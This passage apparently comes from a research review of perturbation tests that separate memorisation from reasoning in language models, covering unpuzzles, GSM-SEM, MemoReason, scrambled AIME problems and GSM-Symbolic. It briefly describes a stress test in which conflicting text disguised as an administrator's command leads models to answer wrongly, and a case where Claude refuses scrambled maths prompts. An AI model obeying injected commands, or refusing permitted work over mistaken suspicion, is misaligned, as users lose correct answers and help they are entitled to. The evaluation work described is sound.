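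Each further correct answer multiplies the odds by 1.8. After five correct answers, the odds are about 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. A wrong answer multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, which cancels nearly three correct ones. Numerical questions give much more evidence per question. If a guesser finds the right number 5% of the time, one correct answer multiplies the odds by 18, almost as much as five correct answers to yes/no questions.

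The 95% figure depends on the five answers being independent. Answers to five near-copies of one problem aren't, because a model that guesses "yes" on the first will probably guess "yes" on the others. This especially affects context-shifted items, since a rewrite keeps the original item's answer. Every faithful rewrite of the trivialised chameleon problem has the answer "yes", so a model that always says "yes" gets all five right, while the reasoner in the example does so only 59% of the time. If the alternative to a reasoner is a model that always says "yes", five correct answers lower the chance that the tested model can reason from 50% to 37%.

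Some models do behave like this. Hasan and colleagues tested the very small model Qwen3 0.6B on questions without negation, where the correct answer was "yes" for valid inferences and "no" for invalid ones. It got 99.7% of the valid inferences right but only 3% of the invalid ones. The team therefore reports a "competence floor", the lower of a model's accuracy on questions with the answer "yes" and its accuracy on questions with the answer "no". A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, one that flips a coin scores 0.5, and a good reasoner scores close to 1. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best reached 0.675.

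A context-shifted control can guard against this by including easy items with the answer "no". For example, one purple and two yellow chameleons can never all become the same colour. The only possible first meeting leaves one yellow and two maroon, the second leaves one maroon and two purple, and the third restores the starting position.

A model that always answers "yes" can't create a wording gap, because it passes or fails both versions together. A model that guesses yes or no with equal probability fails the trivialised item and solves the rewrite in a quarter of all pairs, and does the reverse in another quarter. Counting only the first quarter would make random guessing look like recovery.

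The calculation also shows why a failure in familiar wording is hard to interpret. If that wording misleads the reasoner so often that it solves only 40% of the trivialised items, the reasoner is slightly more likely to fail an item (60%) than the guesser (50%), so a failure is no evidence against the ability. But the experiment is meant to measure how often familiar wording misleads a model that can reason, so that rate isn't known in advance.

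### Must reasoning survive a change of wording?

Suppose a model reliably solves the football-fan problem and reliably fails the chameleon version. Whether it can reason about the problem then depends on what counts as an ability. On one view, an ability must be stable across wordings. An argument's validity depends on its form, so a system that follows the form should treat chameleons and football fans alike. If its answer changes with the characters, something other than the form determined it. Hasan and colleagues take this view when they say that a genuine reasoner would give the same answer in all their wordings.

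Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, puts the requirement into mathematics. Given a text *x*, a language model assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Let *P*(*x*) stand for that set of probabilities, and let *t*(*x*) be the text after a change that preserves its logic. The model is approximately invariant if, for every such change,

distance between *P*(*x*) and *P*(*t*(*x*)) ≤ ε,

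where ε is a small tolerance. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets give to any group of outcomes. If a model says "yes" to the football fans with probability 0.9 and to the chameleons with probability 0.3, and otherwise says "no", the distance between its answers is 0.6. Højer adds a second condition: when a rule of logic leads from one statement to another, the model should give the second a probability close to 1, and should still do so after the wording changes.

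One argument for this view is that training rewards a model for predicting text, which doesn't require it to continue two logically equivalent texts in the same way. Højer argues that any such consistency reflects regularities in the training data and so isn't guaranteed, and that "inference", in the statistical sense of prediction, is a better word than "reasoning" for what models do. A more practical argument is that someone who uses a model to read medical notes can't know in advance which phrasing will make it fail, so an ability that depends on phrasing is of limited use.

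A network can learn a general method even though its training goal doesn't demand one, so the argument from training is weaker than it looks. Strict invariance would also mean that people don't reason. Højer cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who discussed invariance as a principle of rational choice, but their best-known experiments show people breaking it. The tolerance ε softens the requirement, but someone has to choose its size, and reasoning becomes a matter of degree. Højer also holds that such measurements would only illustrate how stable a model's probabilities are. On that view, a model with no wording gap wouldn't count as a reasoner either, so the gap can't settle whether a model reasons.

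In Hasan and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% with "incorrect" to 17.5% with "not correct". Changing the activity in the question, for instance from a party to a meeting, had much less effect, and accuracy typically varied by only 3.4 points across five activities. The models were very sensitive to phrasing but hardly to subject matter. Swapping a party for a meeting is a far smaller change than swapping chameleons for football fans, so the experiment is only loosely comparable to context-shifted items. It does suggest that a new subject matters little when the original wasn't famous.

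### Can an ability be present but unused?

The opposing view starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what someone knows, and performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", but an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. We observe a failure in both cases, so we need other evidence to tell whether the knowledge is missing.

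Firestone's examples from psychology show that such evidence can point to a hidden ability or to a real lack of one. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that float without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they do know and merely have poor control of their hands. Researchers also wondered whether chimpanzees fail to learn speech only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to it, so they raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the failure persisted even when he didn't need to speak.

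Millière and Rathkopf define competence without any reference to knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They list three things that can hide it in a language model:

- The test can demand an unrelated skill. Some models that do badly when asked which of two sentences is better English still give the grammatical sentence a higher probability.
- The model can have too little computation available, as with the glow sticks.
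- One process inside the model can interfere with another.

Interference is the closest match to recitation. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks trained on modular addition, in which totals wrap round like the hours on a clock. A network first memorised the sums in its training data. It then developed a general method, but the memorised answers interfered with it, and the network continued to do badly on new sums until later training removed them. If something similar happens with famous puzzles, a model could be able to pair off two equal groups and still recite the proof about remainders. Nobody has shown that this happens in large models solving word puzzles, so the addition networks are evidence only that it is possible.

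One objection is that this view lets a defender blame any failure on some obstacle, so no test would ever count against the ability. The study of Nim suggests that the defender should name the obstacle, remove it and accept the result. A context-shifted control does this when the suspected obstacle is familiar wording. If the model still fails, the defender has to name and test another obstacle, and each one ruled out makes it more likely that the ability is missing.

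It is also unclear what would count as a language model's competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) identifies competence with the probabilities that the model gives to strings of words, and performance with its answers to prompts. That works for grammar but less well for recitation, since a remembered puzzle presumably affects the probabilities themselves, and reading them directly would not remove that effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar use of probabilities for models that can't answer a psychological test in the required format, and concludes that a single success or failure doesn't settle whether a model has a capacity. People can credit a model with human abilities too readily or dismiss abilities that don't look human.

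Even definitions of capability that allow for unused abilities require more than success on a single wording. *Just aware enough* (2026) summarises Harding and Sharadin's account, on which a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and the success is not a coincidence. Millière and Rathkopf agree that a huge table of memorised sums would not amount to competence at addition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) combines parts of both views. It counts a capability as present only if performance stays above a baseline and survives minor changes in the question and the prompt. It also distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. A model that reliably solves the football-fan version of the problem but fails the chameleon version would fit the latent category.

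Much of the dispute is therefore about what "reasoning" means, but researchers can test part of it. If famous wording merely hides an ability, a model should solve nearly every unfamiliar version of the problem and fail mainly on the one that resembles the famous text. If the model has no stable method, its failures should be scattered across the unfamiliar versions too. Ten rewrites of each item could distinguish these patterns, which a single rewrite can't, and the results would matter to both sides however they define "reasoning".

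### Memorisation, comprehension and reasoning

*Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers, distinguishes memorisation, comprehension and reasoning by the process that produces an answer. Comprehension relies on learned associations that still hold when a question is paraphrased. One of its examples asks where Sammy might go to find people, and the association between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option. Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps, in which both the next step and when to stop depend on what the search has found so far.

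Contamination can change which ability a test measures. If the test problems were in the training data, the model may need only memory to solve them. If the training data contained thousands of similar problems, comprehension may be enough. In the guide's example, a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type may still have to reason through the fourth, while for a model that has seen 10,000, solving the next may be more like muscle memory.

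These definitions limit what a correct answer to a context-shifted item can show. The football-fan problem shares few words with the chameleon puzzle, so a correct answer makes memorisation unlikely. But a model could still have learned from many similar puzzles that two equal groups cancel out. The solution also takes hardly any search, since the writers wanted the answer to be obvious. So the rewrites in the unpuzzles experiment barely test reasoning in the guide's sense, and a model could solve every one through comprehension.

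The guide also argues that a model can't do a search of open-ended length in a single pass through its network and needs to write down intermediate steps. Hasan and colleagues turned thinking off in the models that allowed it and set it to the lowest level in the others. Their results show how much answers depend on wording when models do little or no thinking, but don't show whether the same models would be more consistent if they could think more.

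Because different processes can produce the same answer, the guide ranks evidence for reasoning by level. The lowest level is final answers alone, which includes a wording gap calculated from scores. The next level adds the model's written steps without testing them. At the highest level, someone checks the steps, for which the guide proposes two measures. The step validity rate is the average share of valid steps in a solution. The verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step is valid. A solution with four valid steps and an invalid fifth scores 0.8 on the first measure and 0 on the second. o1's faulty solution to the trivialised chameleon problem would fail the second measure even though its answer, "yes", is correct.

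A model's written steps may be valid without having produced its answer. The guide recommends changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. In a written solution to the trivialised chameleon problem, a researcher could replace 15 purple chameleons with 13, which restores the original puzzle, and let the model continue. If the model ignores the change and still answers "yes", the written steps probably had little effect on the answer. The guide also suggests measuring accuracy under several limits on the number of steps, which would identify failures that occur only because the model has to stop too early.

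## Which ways of altering a problem are used, and how large are the gaps?

Researchers alter problems by making a puzzle trivial, replacing the story, names or numbers, scrambling the text, or adding distracting material. The drops in accuracy range from about 2 percentage points to more than 60, and the largest come from edits of only a few words.

The table sorts the alterations by what they leave alone. The entries for difficulty describe what one would expect, since few teams measure it.

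| Alteration | Logic | Answer | Difficulty | Resemblance to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New story around the same calculation | Same | Same | Meant to be the same | Low |
| New names and numbers in the same text | Same | Changes for many questions | Meant to be the same | High |
| Same logic in another domain or in symbols | Same | Same | Can rise or fall | Low |
| Scrambled text | Same | Same | Higher, because the text needs decoding | Low until decoded |
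| One changed condition | Different | Usually different | Often lower | Very high |
| Added noise, padding or conflicting instructions | Same | Same | Rises with the amount | Falls with the amount |
| Question made unanswerable | No solution | A refusal | Not comparable | High |

Trivialised items are a special case of items with one changed condition, and context-shifted items have a new story or domain. Nearly all the experiments below start from original items, so they test for a drop in performance rather than a recovery.

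### A new story around the same calculation

In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) changed the stories of school mathematics problems but kept the numbers and the answers. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 word problems that developers have long used to test models. In one original problem, Susan bakes 100 cookies for her 6 nephews, and her husband eats 4 of them. In the new version, Mala bakes 100 cupcakes for 6 cousins and finds that 4 have spoiled, so the answer is still 16 each.

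Five language models wrote the new versions by two methods. In one, the model received the question and had to change the facts but keep the numbers. In the other, it received only the worked answer and had to write a question to fit. A program checked that the numbers matched, GPT-4o judged whether the official answer still looked right, and another program removed near-duplicates. People then read every remaining version and rejected about 4%, which left 685.

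An optional filter removes easy rewrites. Three models, none of which are among those tested later, answer each rewrite. The strictest setting removes every rewrite that all three solve. The medium setting keeps some of them, depending on how similar they are to the original.

The team tested 12 models, two of them at two levels of thinking, for 14 sets of scores. It also gave new stories to problems from two existing altered versions of GSM8K. GSM-Symbolic changes names and numbers, and GSM-Plus makes a wider mix of changes. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, from the GSM8K originals.

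| Source problems | Before the new story | New story, no filter | New story, medium filter | New story, strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | −2.3 | −4.0 | −12.0 |
| GSM-Symbolic | −2.4 | −4.0 | −8.3 | −26.2 |
| GSM-Plus | −5.4 | −5.0 | −13.5 | −27.7 |

Singh and colleagues use the medium filter for their main results, and conclude that new stories lower scores most when combined with other changes. Without the filter, the evidence for this is weak. A new story lowers scores by 2.3 points on GSM8K and by a further 1.7 on GSM-Symbolic, with no additional drop on GSM-Plus.

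The filter creates a selection effect because it removes easy items from the rewrites but not from the problems they are compared with. At least one of the three filtering models failed on only 111 of the 685 GSM8K rewrites. If every rewrite counted equally, those 111 would account for about 85% of the total loss, and scores on the other 574 would be only about 0.4 points lower than on the originals. This is a rough estimate because the team first averaged the scores for each original problem.

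Strong models' scores mostly fell only slightly on the unfiltered rewrites. GPT-5 with medium thinking lost 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance, while o3 lost 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2.2. The newer GPT-5.1 lost more than GPT-5, at 2.8 points. Llama 3.1 405B lost the most, at 4.8 points. Plain rewording of the originals lowered scores by 1.2 points on average, and no single model's drop was statistically significant.

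During its quality checks, the team found a faulty rewrite that shows a model can still recite a remembered solution after a problem is rewritten. In the original, 15 litres of peach drink are four-sixths water and 20 litres of grape drink are two-fifths water. Someone spills 6 litres of the peach drink while mixing them, and the question is how much water remains. The answer is 8 + 6 = 14 litres. The rewrite wrongly changed the peach drink to 60% water, which makes the answer 13.4 litres. Llama 4 Maverick still multiplied the remaining 9 litres of peach drink by 2/3 and answered 14. The fraction 2/3 is not in the rewrite, so the model almost certainly remembered it from the original.

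### New names and facts in the same document

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, kept the sentences of a document and replaced its facts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each introduction with invented people, places, organisations, dates and numbers.

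The replacements had to follow rules so that the new text still made sense. If an article lists fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the invented numbers must also add up. The team searched the web to make sure the invented names did not belong to anything real. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them over about 200 hours. Almost half of the questions and answers needed correction.

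A third of the questions have an answer that changes with the facts, such as the number of years between two events. Another third have the same answer in both versions. The rest are about something the document does not mention, so the correct response is that the answer cannot be determined.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents, by 1.3 to 5.3 points. The strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% accuracy, so its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. On reasoning questions whose answer changed with the facts, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points. When the answer stayed the same, only three of the nine showed a significant drop.

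Thinking did not narrow the gap between factual and fictitious documents. OLMo 3 7B Think, a small model trained to reason in writing, scored 15.0 points higher than its non-thinking counterpart on reasoning questions about the factual documents and 12.6 points higher on those about the fictitious ones.

When these models failed a reasoning question about a fictitious document, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. In the unpuzzles experiment, by contrast, 45% of wrong answers were near-copies of the original puzzle's solution. The invented names might have kept the models from remembering the real facts, so the team also tried keeping the famous names and changing only the numbers and dates. The four models it tested this way still gave the real-world answer in only about 2% to 3% of their failures.

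Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps models reason in some way beyond recalling answers. However, their measure of recall covers only failures on the fictitious documents. A model that misreads the article about Apollo 11 but remembers the landing date scores a point on the factual version, and this can't be detected from its answers on the fictitious version. Recall could therefore be inflating the factual scores.

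Some of the gap is also unrelated to reasoning. When a stated fact was altered, all nine models lost between 1.9 and 9.3 points even on questions that only required finding it. A made-up name like "Velanthor" may be harder to find and copy than the name of a famous country.

The team searched the training text of OLMo 3 7B Think and found that documents whose names occur more often there did not show larger drops (the correlation was −0.10, not distinguishable from zero). Fascendini and colleagues found a clearer link for riddles, perhaps because they measured how well each model could reproduce a particular text. The average frequency of all the names in a document is a much cruder measure.

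### The same logic in other domains

ContextHub, a benchmark of logic problems, presents the same formulas in twelve subject domains and in abstract symbols. A model that does badly in one domain but well in the other eleven probably has trouble with that subject. The symbolic version removes the story, so everyday knowledge can't help or mislead the model.

Singh and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind on 160 problems from LogicBench, a 2024 collection of logic questions. In one problem, taking the bus gets Emily to work on time and taking the train gets her to her lectures. She takes at least one of them, so she is on time for work or attends her lectures. The rewrite replaces the bus and the train with solar panels and wind turbines. Changing the subjects made little difference across the whole set. Llama 4 Scout went from 92.8% to 92.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 85.0% to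 87.6%.

The same two models lost about 5 points on rewritten timetable puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, an older and better-known benchmark, and gained about 3 on a recent set of questions about tables. Singh and colleagues suggest that the drop occurred because models had memorised the older set. Errors in the rewrites may explain it instead. In the one timetable rewrite they print, a restaurant has a happy hour from 2pm to 5pm and serves dinner from 5pm to 10pm, and the question asks for the period that covers both. The official answer is 2pm to 8pm, and the correct answer, 2pm to 10pm, is not among the choices. People checked all the GSM8K rewrites, but the team reports no such check for the timetable rewrites.

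### Scrambled text

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer program to scramble the text, so the mathematics cannot change by accident. The problems come from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. The program has 13 ways of scrambling a problem, including reversing the order of the words, spelling each word backwards, alternating the letters of two different problems, and writing the text into a grid that must be read along a zigzag path. Every prompt explains how to undo the scrambling, and the team used another program to confirm that the original text can be recovered.

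GPT-5.4 lost 7% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 10%. The open-weight models did much worse, with Qwen3 30B losing 47% and Nemotron 7B losing 55%. Even the leading models had weak spots. Gemini scored 98% when the snake ran along the rows of the grid but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1% on the same two layouts, respectively.

Golikov and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of open-weight models depends too heavily on ordinary formatting, but a model that cannot unscramble the text never gets to attempt the mathematics. Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 0% when the letters of two problems alternated. They could not decode the text, so these scores don't measure their reasoning. The open-weight models had between 7 and 120 billion parameters and were probably much smaller than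 the closed ones, so size may explain much of the gap between the two groups.

The limit on answer length could have added to the failures. Models had to finish within 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On problems written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron 7B used 27,000 tokens on average and got none right. Because that average is so close to the limit, many of its answers probably stopped before reaching a conclusion.

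The team also asked models to solve several unscrambled problems in one prompt and scored only the last. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well, but Claude Opus 4.6 and every open-weight model lost accuracy. This shows that the weaker models have trouble with more than decoding scrambled text, although the cause could be the length of the text they had already written.

### When a refusal counts as an error

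Claude Opus 4.6 is the exception among the leading models, with an average drop of 41.7% on the scrambled problems. Golikov and colleagues attribute the drop to refusals, which they score as wrong answers. Claude declined most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and they suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Their chart of results shades refusals and failed answers alike.

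How we interpret the drop would depend on how often the model refused to answer. Suppose a model solved 95% of the plain problems and 53% of the scrambled ones. If it refused 40% of the scrambled prompts, it solved 53 of every 60 it answered, or 88%, which is close to its performance on the plain problems. If it refused only 10%, it solved 53 of every 90 it answered, or 59%, and most of the drop came from wrong answers.

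Scoring only the answered prompts can mislead too, because the refused ones may be the hardest. It is safer to calculate a range. If the model refused 40% of the prompts, its true score would be between 53% (if it would have failed all of them) and 93% (if it would have solved all of them). Golikov and colleagues give no refusal rate for Claude, so readers can't calculate this range from their text. Claude's losses on the unscrambled sequences also suggest that refusals are not its only problem.

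It makes sense to report a refusal as a failure, since someone who needed the answer didn't get it, but it would be a mistake to treat the refusal as evidence about mathematical ability. In other tests, refusing is the right response. A third of the MemoReason questions have no answer in the document, so a model that refuses too readily would gain points there and lose them on scrambled text.

### One changed condition

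The largest drops come from changing only one condition of a problem. DeepSeek-R1 lost 63 points on RoR-Bench, the set by Yan and colleagues that includes the two-car problem.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues similarly made 149 altered puzzles from 25 originals, changing conditions or numbers by hand so that the remembered answer would be wrong. The originals came from Wikipedia, puzzle forums and collections of brainteasers, along with some that ChatGPT wrote and people edited. In one altered puzzle, the goal is to measure exactly 4 litres with jugs, but one jug already holds 4 litres, so no pouring is needed. One response was that it takes a single pour.

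Another altered puzzle offers a condemned man a choice of three rooms, one of which contains lions that have not eaten for three days. In the well-known version, the lions have not eaten for years, so they must be dead. One model chose the room with the lions and explained that after three days they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe their changes as preserving the reasoning of the original, but the jug puzzle is a trivialised item that no longer requires any. Recitation may explain why scores drop so much more on such puzzles than on new stories. A model that recites the remembered method still gets the right answer when only the story is new, but usually gets the wrong one when a condition has changed.

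Newer and stronger models solved more of these puzzles, but they missed some that weaker models solved. The thinking model o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but missed 25 that the older model solved.

The team also tried a prompt that told models to read the problem twice, make no unstated assumptions and use no memorised solutions. Five small open-weight models improved by 5 to 10 points, but the best of them still failed 44% of the puzzles. The gain may have been small because models often cannot detect when they are reciting a memorised solution.

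### Raising the severity step by step

Most experiments apply each alteration at one strength. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tests five increasing strengths on the same 100 GSM8K problems that Singh and colleagues used. Six of its seven families of changes keep the answer the same (paraphrase, spelling noise, altered formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding, and instructions that conflict with the task). The seventh makes the question unanswerable.

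A language model generated 5,673 candidates, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks. The checks tested whether the numbers and meaning were unchanged or, in the seventh family, whether the question had no answer. They did not depend on whether the tested models succeeded, so they avoid the selection effect in the filtered GSM-SEM scores.

For five of the families, the level depends on how much of the text changed:

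severity = 1 − 2*M* / *T*,

where *M* is the number of characters that match between the two versions and *T* is their combined length. If someone pads a 200-character problem to 400 characters and leaves the original words intact, *M* is 200 and *T* is 600, so the severity is 0.33. Making the two cars drive apart would score close to zero, although it changes the answer. The scale therefore measures how much text has changed, and says little about how difficult the problem has become.

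Golsefid's stability score is accuracy with more weight on the severely altered items. The table compares it with accuracy on the unaltered problems, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Family | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered problems | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrase | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Spelling noise | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
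| Formatting | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Padding | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Unanswerable questions | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The two stronger models stayed within 3 points of their normal accuracy on all five families that only change or add text. Of the two weaker models, GPT-4o mini was particularly weak on problems with extra material, and Phi-4-mini on problems with misspellings. All four models are from 2024 or 2025, so current models would probably do at least as well on the surface changes.

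Every model had trouble with conflicting instructions. Golsefid defines collapse as the first level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its starting accuracy. GPT-4o mini collapsed at level 2, where the added text hints at a wrong operation. o4-mini and Gemini collapsed only at level 5, where the text is disguised as an administrator's command. A model that obeys this command answers incorrectly because it followed the wrong instruction, not because it got the arithmetic wrong.

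The models correctly handled 92% to 95% of the questions that lacked essential information. Three of the four flagged only 7% or 8% of the questions with an impossible premise and calculated a number for the rest, while Phi-4-mini, the weakest at ordinary arithmetic, flagged 47%. These figures need some caution because the prompt asked for a final numerical answer, which discourages a refusal, and the judge was GPT-4o mini, one of the models under test. Golsefid did not check its verdicts against human judgments.

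o4-mini's average over all seven families falls sharply at level 5, to 0.65 from 0.98 on the unaltered problems. The drop comes largely from the mixture of questions rather than from a breaking point. The five levels of the unanswerable family are five different types of question, and level 5 is the one with impossible premises. Anyone comparing models on such a scale should look at each family separately.

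### Behaviour in place of ability

Researchers also alter tests of whether a model behaves well, not just tests of whether it can solve a problem. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to behave better in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the training cases looked quite different from the test. A good score on familiar cases may therefore reflect a habit tied to those cases, much as a correct answer to a famous puzzle may reflect memory. The audits are a looser comparison than a context-shifted item because they change the situation as well as the wording.

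## Is the altered problem harder for some other reason?

Extra demands, such as larger numbers, more steps or unfamiliar rules, can make an altered item harder for reasons unrelated to memory. In a perturbation test, they lower scores on the altered items, so memorisation looks more damaging than it is. In a context-shifted control, a rewrite that is harder than its trivialised item makes the wording gap look smaller than it is, and an easier rewrite makes it look larger.

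The longest argument over extra demands concerns school mathematics.

### A drop on school mathematics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether high scores on GSM8K, the public set of school word problems, reflected reasoning or contamination. They picked 100 questions at random and turned each into a template by replacing only the names and numbers with variables. Rules for each template keep the problem sensible, for example by ensuring that divisions come out whole. The researchers filled each template 50 times, producing 5,000 altered items, and tested 25 models. Every prompt began with eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps.

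In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, 22 of the 25 models did worse on the altered items than on the 100 originals. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, and the older Phi-2 fell from 53.0% to 41.4%. The strongest models' scores barely changed, and GPT-4o's went from 95.0% to 94.9%. Scores also fell when the team added one or two conditions to each problem. Another variant added an irrelevant remark, which raises a separate question about how to read the problem. The team hypothesised that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead copy steps from their training data.

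Scores stayed closer to the originals when the team changed only the names than when it changed the numbers. Recitation would produce this pattern, since a remembered answer is still right when the names change but wrong when the numbers do. Arithmetic errors would also produce it if the new numbers were larger. A model that understands every problem but sometimes makes mistakes in long sums would then lose points on the new numbers but not on the new names.

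### Were the new numbers larger?

Three critics examine this possibility in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They look at the one template that the paper prints in full. In the original question, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the number of toys to 62, so the answer is 14 balls. The template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the answer from between 85 and 200, so it can never produce the original question, and every altered version has a larger total and a larger answer.

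To estimate the effect, the critics tested two small models on plain additions and fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from the number of digits and carries. They then treated the toy problem as three sums in a row. With the template's numbers, Phi-3.5-mini's predicted chances of getting each sum right are 94.9%, 94.1% and 92.0%, which multiply to an 82.1% chance of getting all three right. With smaller ranges that include the original values, that chance rises to 86.6%.

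The 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points that Phi-3.5-mini lost in the original experiment. (The model's actual score on the altered items was also 82.1%, by coincidence.) For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which adds more reliably, the smaller ranges raise the chance only from 98.2% to 99.0%. So how much the same template tests arithmetic depends on the model.

This calculation covers one template out of 100, and it predicts errors from separate additions instead of counting them in the models' solutions. Mirzadeh and colleagues counted them for one model, Google's Gemma2-9b-it. They extracted every equation it wrote and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered items. On problems with three calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by about 1.7 points if every arithmetic error led to a wrong answer. Its score fell by 7.9 points, so arithmetic errors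 probably explain only a small part of the drop.

The critics make a similar point about the longer problems. Extra conditions require extra calculations, and each calculation adds a chance of error. In the paper's example about the price of a phone call, the standard version takes about four calculations and the version with two more conditions takes about nine. If a model gets each calculation right 95% of the time, five more would lower a score of 82% to about 64%. Phi-3.5-mini fell to 44.8%. Calculation errors at that rate would leave much of the drop unexplained, though a longer problem also gives a model more conditions to keep track of. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 92.7% on the standard version and 94.0% on the longest one, so it could handle both the extra calculations and the extra conditions.

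Mirzadeh and colleagues had to widen the number ranges a little to get 50 valid versions of each question, and found more three-digit answers as a result. They judged this harmless because Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium added and subtracted numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But those two were among the stronger open models in the study, so their accuracy is little evidence of how well the weaker ones do arithmetic.

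### Measuring the load of the numbers

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment with 20 of the 25 models and examined all the questions. Their measure of how heavy a question's numbers are, which we can call its digit load, is

digit load = sum of log₁₀(*n*) over every whole number *n* written in digits.

Each extra digit in a number adds 1 to the load. The original problem about toys has a load of log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62, or about 5.1. One altered version has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys, for a load of about 7.4. Mistral-7B-Instruct, one of the models tested, added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80 and answered that the problem contained an error. The wrong sum was an arithmetic error, but subtracting the larger number from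 the smaller was a different kind of error, so a single wrong answer can include both.

The team used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare all the numbers in the altered items with those in the originals. The test measures the largest gap between the two sets in the share of numbers below any given size. That gap was 0.12, or 12 percentage points, with the altered items shifted towards larger numbers. With this many numbers, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly".

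### What a mixed-effects model does

The 5,000 altered items come from only 100 templates, and some templates are much easier than others. Treating every answer as independent evidence would overstate how much the experiment can show. Długosz and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, a type of regression that allows for groups of related observations. Their first version, which they fitted separately for each language model, is

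log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × altered + *u*(template).

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The variable "altered" is 1 for an altered item and 0 for an original, and *b* measures how much harder the altered items are. *u* measures how easy each template is for the model. It is called a random effect because it varies by template, while *b* is a fixed effect because it is the same for all templates. A regression with both is called "mixed".

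The second version adds a term for the numbers:

log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × altered + *c* × digit load + *u*(template).

Here *c* measures the effect of each extra unit of digit load, and *b* measures the difference between altered and original items that remains after accounting for the size of the numbers. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by 0.74. Going from a load of 5.1 to 7.4 would roughly halve the odds, turning an 80% chance of success into about 67%.

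To judge whether *b* could be zero, the team refitted the regression 2,000 times, each time on 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. They counted the effect as significant if *b* had the same sign in nearly all the refits.

### How much of the drop is left?

Eight of the 20 models scored significantly lower on the altered items, but only Phi-2's drop was still significant after the team corrected for having run 20 tests. The other models' drops may still be real. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the altered items, and the average drop over all 20 was 5.3 points. With 100 original questions, a real drop of that size in a single model is hard to tell from chance.

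The table shows the eight models. An odds ratio of 0.5 means the odds of a correct answer are half as high on altered items as on originals.

| Model | Original items (%) | Altered items (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for digit load | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
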